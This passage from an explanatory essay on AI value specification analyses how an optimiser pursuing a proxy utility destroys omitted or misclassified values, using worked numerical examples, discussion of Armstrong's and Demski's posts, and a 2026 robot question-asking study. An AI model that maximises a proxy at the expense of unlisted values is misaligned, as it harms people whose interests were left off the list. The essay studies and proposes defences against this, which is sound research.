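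Both conditions hold in the 20-unit example. The best outcome is worth 40, the starting point 22 and the outcome under the proxy 20. By Neth's two measures, the proxy loses 20 points compared with the ideal and 2 compared with the status quo. If y had started at 8 instead of 10, the starting point would have been worth 18, so Actual Balance would fail and the agent would end up better off than it started (own calculation).

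Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the first theorem supplies the rest of the argument. It is still a better guide than compactness because designers can use it to ask whether a world with none of a given feature would be worse than the present one, whatever we got in exchange. For a necessary variable the answer is always yes, as long as the present has positive value and the variable can fall to zero or below. For a linear variable, the answer depends on how much there is to gain.

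All these results concern the eventual outcome of optimisation. They don't show how soon the harm begins, and Neth notes that a proxy may work well for a while.

### Variables in the wrong class

A variable can be on the list but in the wrong class, and so get the wrong kind of protection. Armstrong's 2021 essay treats a misclassified variable and a forgotten one as equally dangerous.

Suppose v is a disaster variable with a penalty of e^(−v), but the designers have listed it as linear, worth one point per unit. The agent can trade away units of v for two points each, from v = 0 down to v = −10. It calculates a net gain of one point per trade, so it makes all ten. It actually gains 20 points and incurs a penalty of about 22,000. It would have made the same trades if v had not been on the list (own calculation).

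However, omitting a variable can be worse than putting it in the wrong class. If the agent gained only half a point for each unit of v it gave up, it would keep v if v were listed as linear, but give up all of it if v were missing from the list. Putting a variable in the wrong class therefore protects it only against trades that gain little per unit.

More importantly, an agent can average over its doubts about the class of a listed variable. Suppose it has credence 0.9 that v is linear and 0.1 that v is a disaster variable. It stops selling when another unit of v is worth two points to it:

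0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−v) = 2,

which happens at v = −2.4. If v really is a disaster variable, the trades have cost about 5 points on balance instead of 22,000. With a credence of only 0.01 in the disaster reading, the agent stops at −4.6 and loses about 91 points (own calculation).

The opposite mistake does much less harm. If v is really linear but the agent is sure it is a disaster variable, the agent stops selling at −0.7 and forgoes about 9 points (own calculation). Designers who are unsure which class a variable belongs to should therefore give some credence to the more dangerous one, but they can't do this for a variable they haven't thought of.

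### How much people leave out

People seem to forget many of their objectives, even when the decision is their own. In three studies reported in *Generating Objectives* (2008), Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney asked people to list their objectives for a decision that was important to them, and then to pick out the relevant ones from a longer list. Participants had failed to name nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and they considered the missing objectives about as important as those they had named. A case study at a technology firm gave similar results.

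The true share of missing objectives may be higher, because participants could only recognise what was on the longer list. But some may have agreed that an objective was relevant simply because somebody had suggested it.

A list with half the variables missing can still be useful for ordinary choices. Suppose that all the variables are equally important, that they are independent and normally distributed across the options, and that the agent has listed half of them. When it compares two randomly chosen options, it picks the better one 75 per cent of the time. If the listed and unlisted totals instead have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 83 per cent. It falls to 67 per cent if the correlation is −0.5, and the agent does no better than chance if the correlation is −1 (own calculation).

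We should expect a negative correlation between listed and unlisted variables when an agent optimises hard. Once all resources are in use, the agent can improve the listed variables only by taking resources from the unlisted ones. So evidence that a short list works well for everyday decisions, where the options already exist, does not show that the list is safe to give to an agent that can create its own options.

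### Uncertainty about the size of the error

If the agent cannot name the missing variable, perhaps it can represent the total effect of everything it has missed. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong writes true utility as

U = V + W,

where V is the proxy and W is an unknown error, itself a function of what happens. The agent has a probability distribution over the possible functions W.

If the distribution is symmetric, so that every W is as likely as −W, the errors cancel and the expected value of U is V. The agent therefore maximises V, even though it knows that this proxy is wrong. In the 20-unit example, V is x and the error is 2y. An agent that thought 2y and −2y equally likely would still put all 20 units into x.

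Armstrong responds that people also expect maximising a proxy too hard to do harm. His example is a nail factory whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal it makes. A powerful optimiser would produce vast quantities of metal and hardly any usable nails. If the distribution were symmetric, the true utility could also be V − W, which is twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, and the same policy would score very highly. Nobody thinks the factory is meant to maximise that quantity, so the distribution should not be symmetric.

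To express this exactly, let π₀ be some default policy and π* the policy that maximises the proxy. The belief that maximising does harm is

E(U | π₀) > E(U | π*).

Replacing U with V + W and rearranging gives

E(W | π₀) − E(W | π*) > C, where C = E(V | π*) − E(V | π₀).

C cannot be negative, because π* is the best policy for V. At most one of W and −W can meet the condition, so the errors no longer cancel. The condition also becomes stricter as the agent becomes more capable, because a more capable agent can raise V further.

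This can work very well when the agent knows the form of the error. Suppose it knows that W = cy but thinks c is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 3. The default is the starting point, x = 2 and y = 10, and maximising the proxy leads to x = 20 and y = 0. C is then 18, so 10c must be greater than 18, which means c is above 1.8. The remaining values average 2.4, so the agent switches all 20 units to y (own calculation).

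But this agent already has y in its formula. A commenter objected that if W can be almost any function, the condition gives little information about policies other than π₀ and π*. The agent can choose a different policy that scores nearly as high on the proxy and is just as harmful. Suppose π* scores 20 on the proxy, another policy scores 19.9, and the errors of the two policies are unrelated. Ruling out π* leaves the agent's estimate for the other policy at 19.9, so the agent chooses that policy (own calculation). A reply in the thread agreed that a single bit of information doesn't help much.

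The commenter suggested extending the condition to every policy that does too well on the proxy, but suspected that this might be a complicated way to describe a *satisficer*, an agent that stops when the result is good enough. Designers would also have to decide how well is too well, so they would face the same problem of setting a parameter as with the quantiliser and the other cautious rules.

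Another question is why people should expect harm at all. For any proxy V that overstates the true utility U, there is a mirror-image proxy 2U − V that understates it by the same amount. In an exchange about this symmetry in *The reverse Goodhart problem*, one commenter argues that the mirror image is cheating, because nobody could construct it without already knowing U. People choose real proxies because they correlated with the true goal in past experience, and most functions with that property will diverge from it near the extremes. This answer is persuasive, but it also suggests that people have less reason to expect harm from proxies they have tested over a wide range.

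### A utility for the unimagined

In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø add a catch-all consequence to the agent's list to represent anything it has not thought of and cannot describe. The agent gives this consequence a utility and a probability, like any other. In their approach, a discovery does not change the relative probabilities of the events the agent already knew about, so an event that was twice as likely as another before the discovery is still twice as likely afterward.

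A catch-all affects a choice only if some options are more likely than others to lead to surprises. Suppose the ministry thinks that an unforeseen loss would lower a site's score by 200 points. If it puts the chance of such a loss at 3 per cent for an untouched site and 0.5 per cent for an existing airfield, the catch-all takes 6 points off the first and 1 off the second. To be chosen, the untouched site must then be at least 5 points better on the listed variables (own calculation). This gives the burial ground some protection even though nobody thought to list burial grounds as a variable.

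The ministry could estimate the probability from how often past projects on untouched land ran into something that nobody had listed. The utility is harder to estimate, because the worst surprises may not have happened yet. It could be positive if surprises are often pleasant.

With a powerful optimiser, the penalty has to grow with the amount of disturbance. If it were a fixed number for each site, the agent could keep making its plan more extreme without increasing the penalty. In the 20-unit example, suppose the agent loses λ points for every unit by which it changes something not on its list. It uses the eight idle units and then, if λ is above 1, stops at x = 10 (own calculation). This penalty is a softer version of the rule that forbids any change to omitted attributes.

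The penalty requires the agent to notice that y is changing, even though it doesn't know that y has value. This is often realistic. The burial ground may well be on the ministry's map and missing only from the list of things that matter. The penalty does not protect a variable that is missing from both.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

Learning from evidence may not correct an agent's list of variables. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski points out that the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning, the updating of credences on evidence, depend on *realizability*, the assumption that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. If a value-relevant variable is missing from the list, every candidate utility function is false and the assumption fails. The agent's credences may then never settle, however much evidence it collects.

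In the 20-unit example, suppose that people report their true utility and the agent considers only functions in which each unit of x adds a fixed amount. Reported utility rises by one point per unit as x goes from 2 to 10, so the agent concludes that x is good. It then falls by one point per unit as x goes from 10 to 20, so the agent concludes that x is bad. If the agent moves back and forth between these ranges, its conclusion can keep changing (own calculation). No amount of data will lead it to the right answer, which is that x is always good and something else is being lost.

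In his comments, Armstrong agreed that realizability is needed but thought his own approach could secure it. He defines the correct utility function as the result of a procedure that builds it from facts about people. The correct function is then among the hypotheses by definition, provided the set contains everything the procedure could produce. He added that designers don't have to foresee every problem, as long as they define something that would recognise a problem as one when it arose.

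Demski still preferred methods that work without the assumption, because a large enough set of hypotheses may be impossible in practice and because people may not have an exact utility function. Armstrong's second suggestion is more promising for missing variables. Most officials would not have listed burial grounds, but they would object at once to a plan that showed a runway across one.

An agent can also look for signs that its list is incomplete. In the example, no function of x alone fits the reports, which is a reason to suspect a missing variable. Some robots already run a similar test by checking how well their hypotheses explain a person's actions and flagging any they cannot explain.

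### Asking about neglected features

A robot that can tell where its information is weak can ask for more. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that learn a reward function from demonstrations. People who show a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may attend carefully to the laptop on the table but give little attention to the cup's distance from a person. The robot then learns a misleading weight for that distance. This goes beyond the uncertainty in inverse reward design, where the training world contained no lava, because here the robot has bad data on the feature rather than none.

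The method first sorts the features into those the demonstrations covered well, those they neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It uses an earlier method to detect neglect from statistical patterns in the demonstrations, and a language model to help judge relevance. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-covered features, discards what it has learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the weights of the irrelevant ones are close to zero. It then shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair it expects to learn the most from. Most of these questions concern the neglected features, because most of the robot's remaining uncertainty is about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

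Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes with a robot arm. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant objects, and the demonstrations neglected one or two of the relevant features. They scored the robot by the true reward of the movements it ranked highest. The method did 13.0 per cent better than a standard question-asking method after five questions and 11.3 per cent better after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest advantage was 30.8 per cent, after four questions.

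In a further study, 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks in every condition. Correcting the robot's initial beliefs and explaining its uncertainty each led to better rewards, and doing both worked best. The explanations made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not clearly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

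The simulations also showed that if people always think only about the neglected feature when they answer, the robot learns nothing about how to balance it against the rest. With one neglected feature, the robot's performance with explanations peaked early and then declined. A ministry that asked the public only about birds would have the same difficulty weighing birds against noise.

These results are encouraging, but the study was small and gave the robot the correct sorting of features in every condition. In practice, errors in the sorting would carry over into the questions. The method can correct a bad estimate for a listed feature, but it also assumes that the list includes every relevant feature, so the robot can't ask about one that is missing.

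### When to wait

Learning takes time and usually uses resources, so the agent needs to know when it is worth the delay. For a listed variable, this is a standard calculation. In the linear 20-unit example, an agent with credence q that y matters gets the larger of 20 and 40q if it acts on the mixture now. If it first finds out whether y matters, it gets 20 when y does not matter and 40 when it does, or 20 + 20q on average. Finding out is worth 5 points when q is 0.25 and 10 points when q is 0.5, where the gain is largest. Waiting is still worthwhile if it uses less than a fifth of the budget in the first case or less than a third in the second (own calculation).

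As with the birds' nesting ground, waiting is more valuable if the agent can't undo what it does. If it could move units back from x to y at no cost, it might as well act on its best guess and change course later. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* similarly recommends that AI systems preserve their ability to satisfy any of the candidate utility functions while they gather evidence about which is right.

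An unlisted variable has no q, but the agent can estimate the chance that an investigation will find something important. Suppose that building on the cheapest site gains the ministry 3 points, that a survey loses it half a point, and that the survey would reveal anything whose destruction would lose it 100 points. If the chance of finding such a thing is r, building at once is worth 3 − 100r and surveying first is worth 3(1 − r) − 0.5. The survey is the best choice when r is between about 0.5 and 83 per cent. Below that range the ministry should build at once, and above it the ministry should leave the site alone without a survey (own calculation).

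The calculation assumes that the survey can find things not on the list. A survey that only counts birds and measures noise will not find a burial ground, so waiting for its results would waste time. Since people recognise many more objectives than they can name, the ministry would learn more by showing nearby residents a detailed plan and asking what they would object to.
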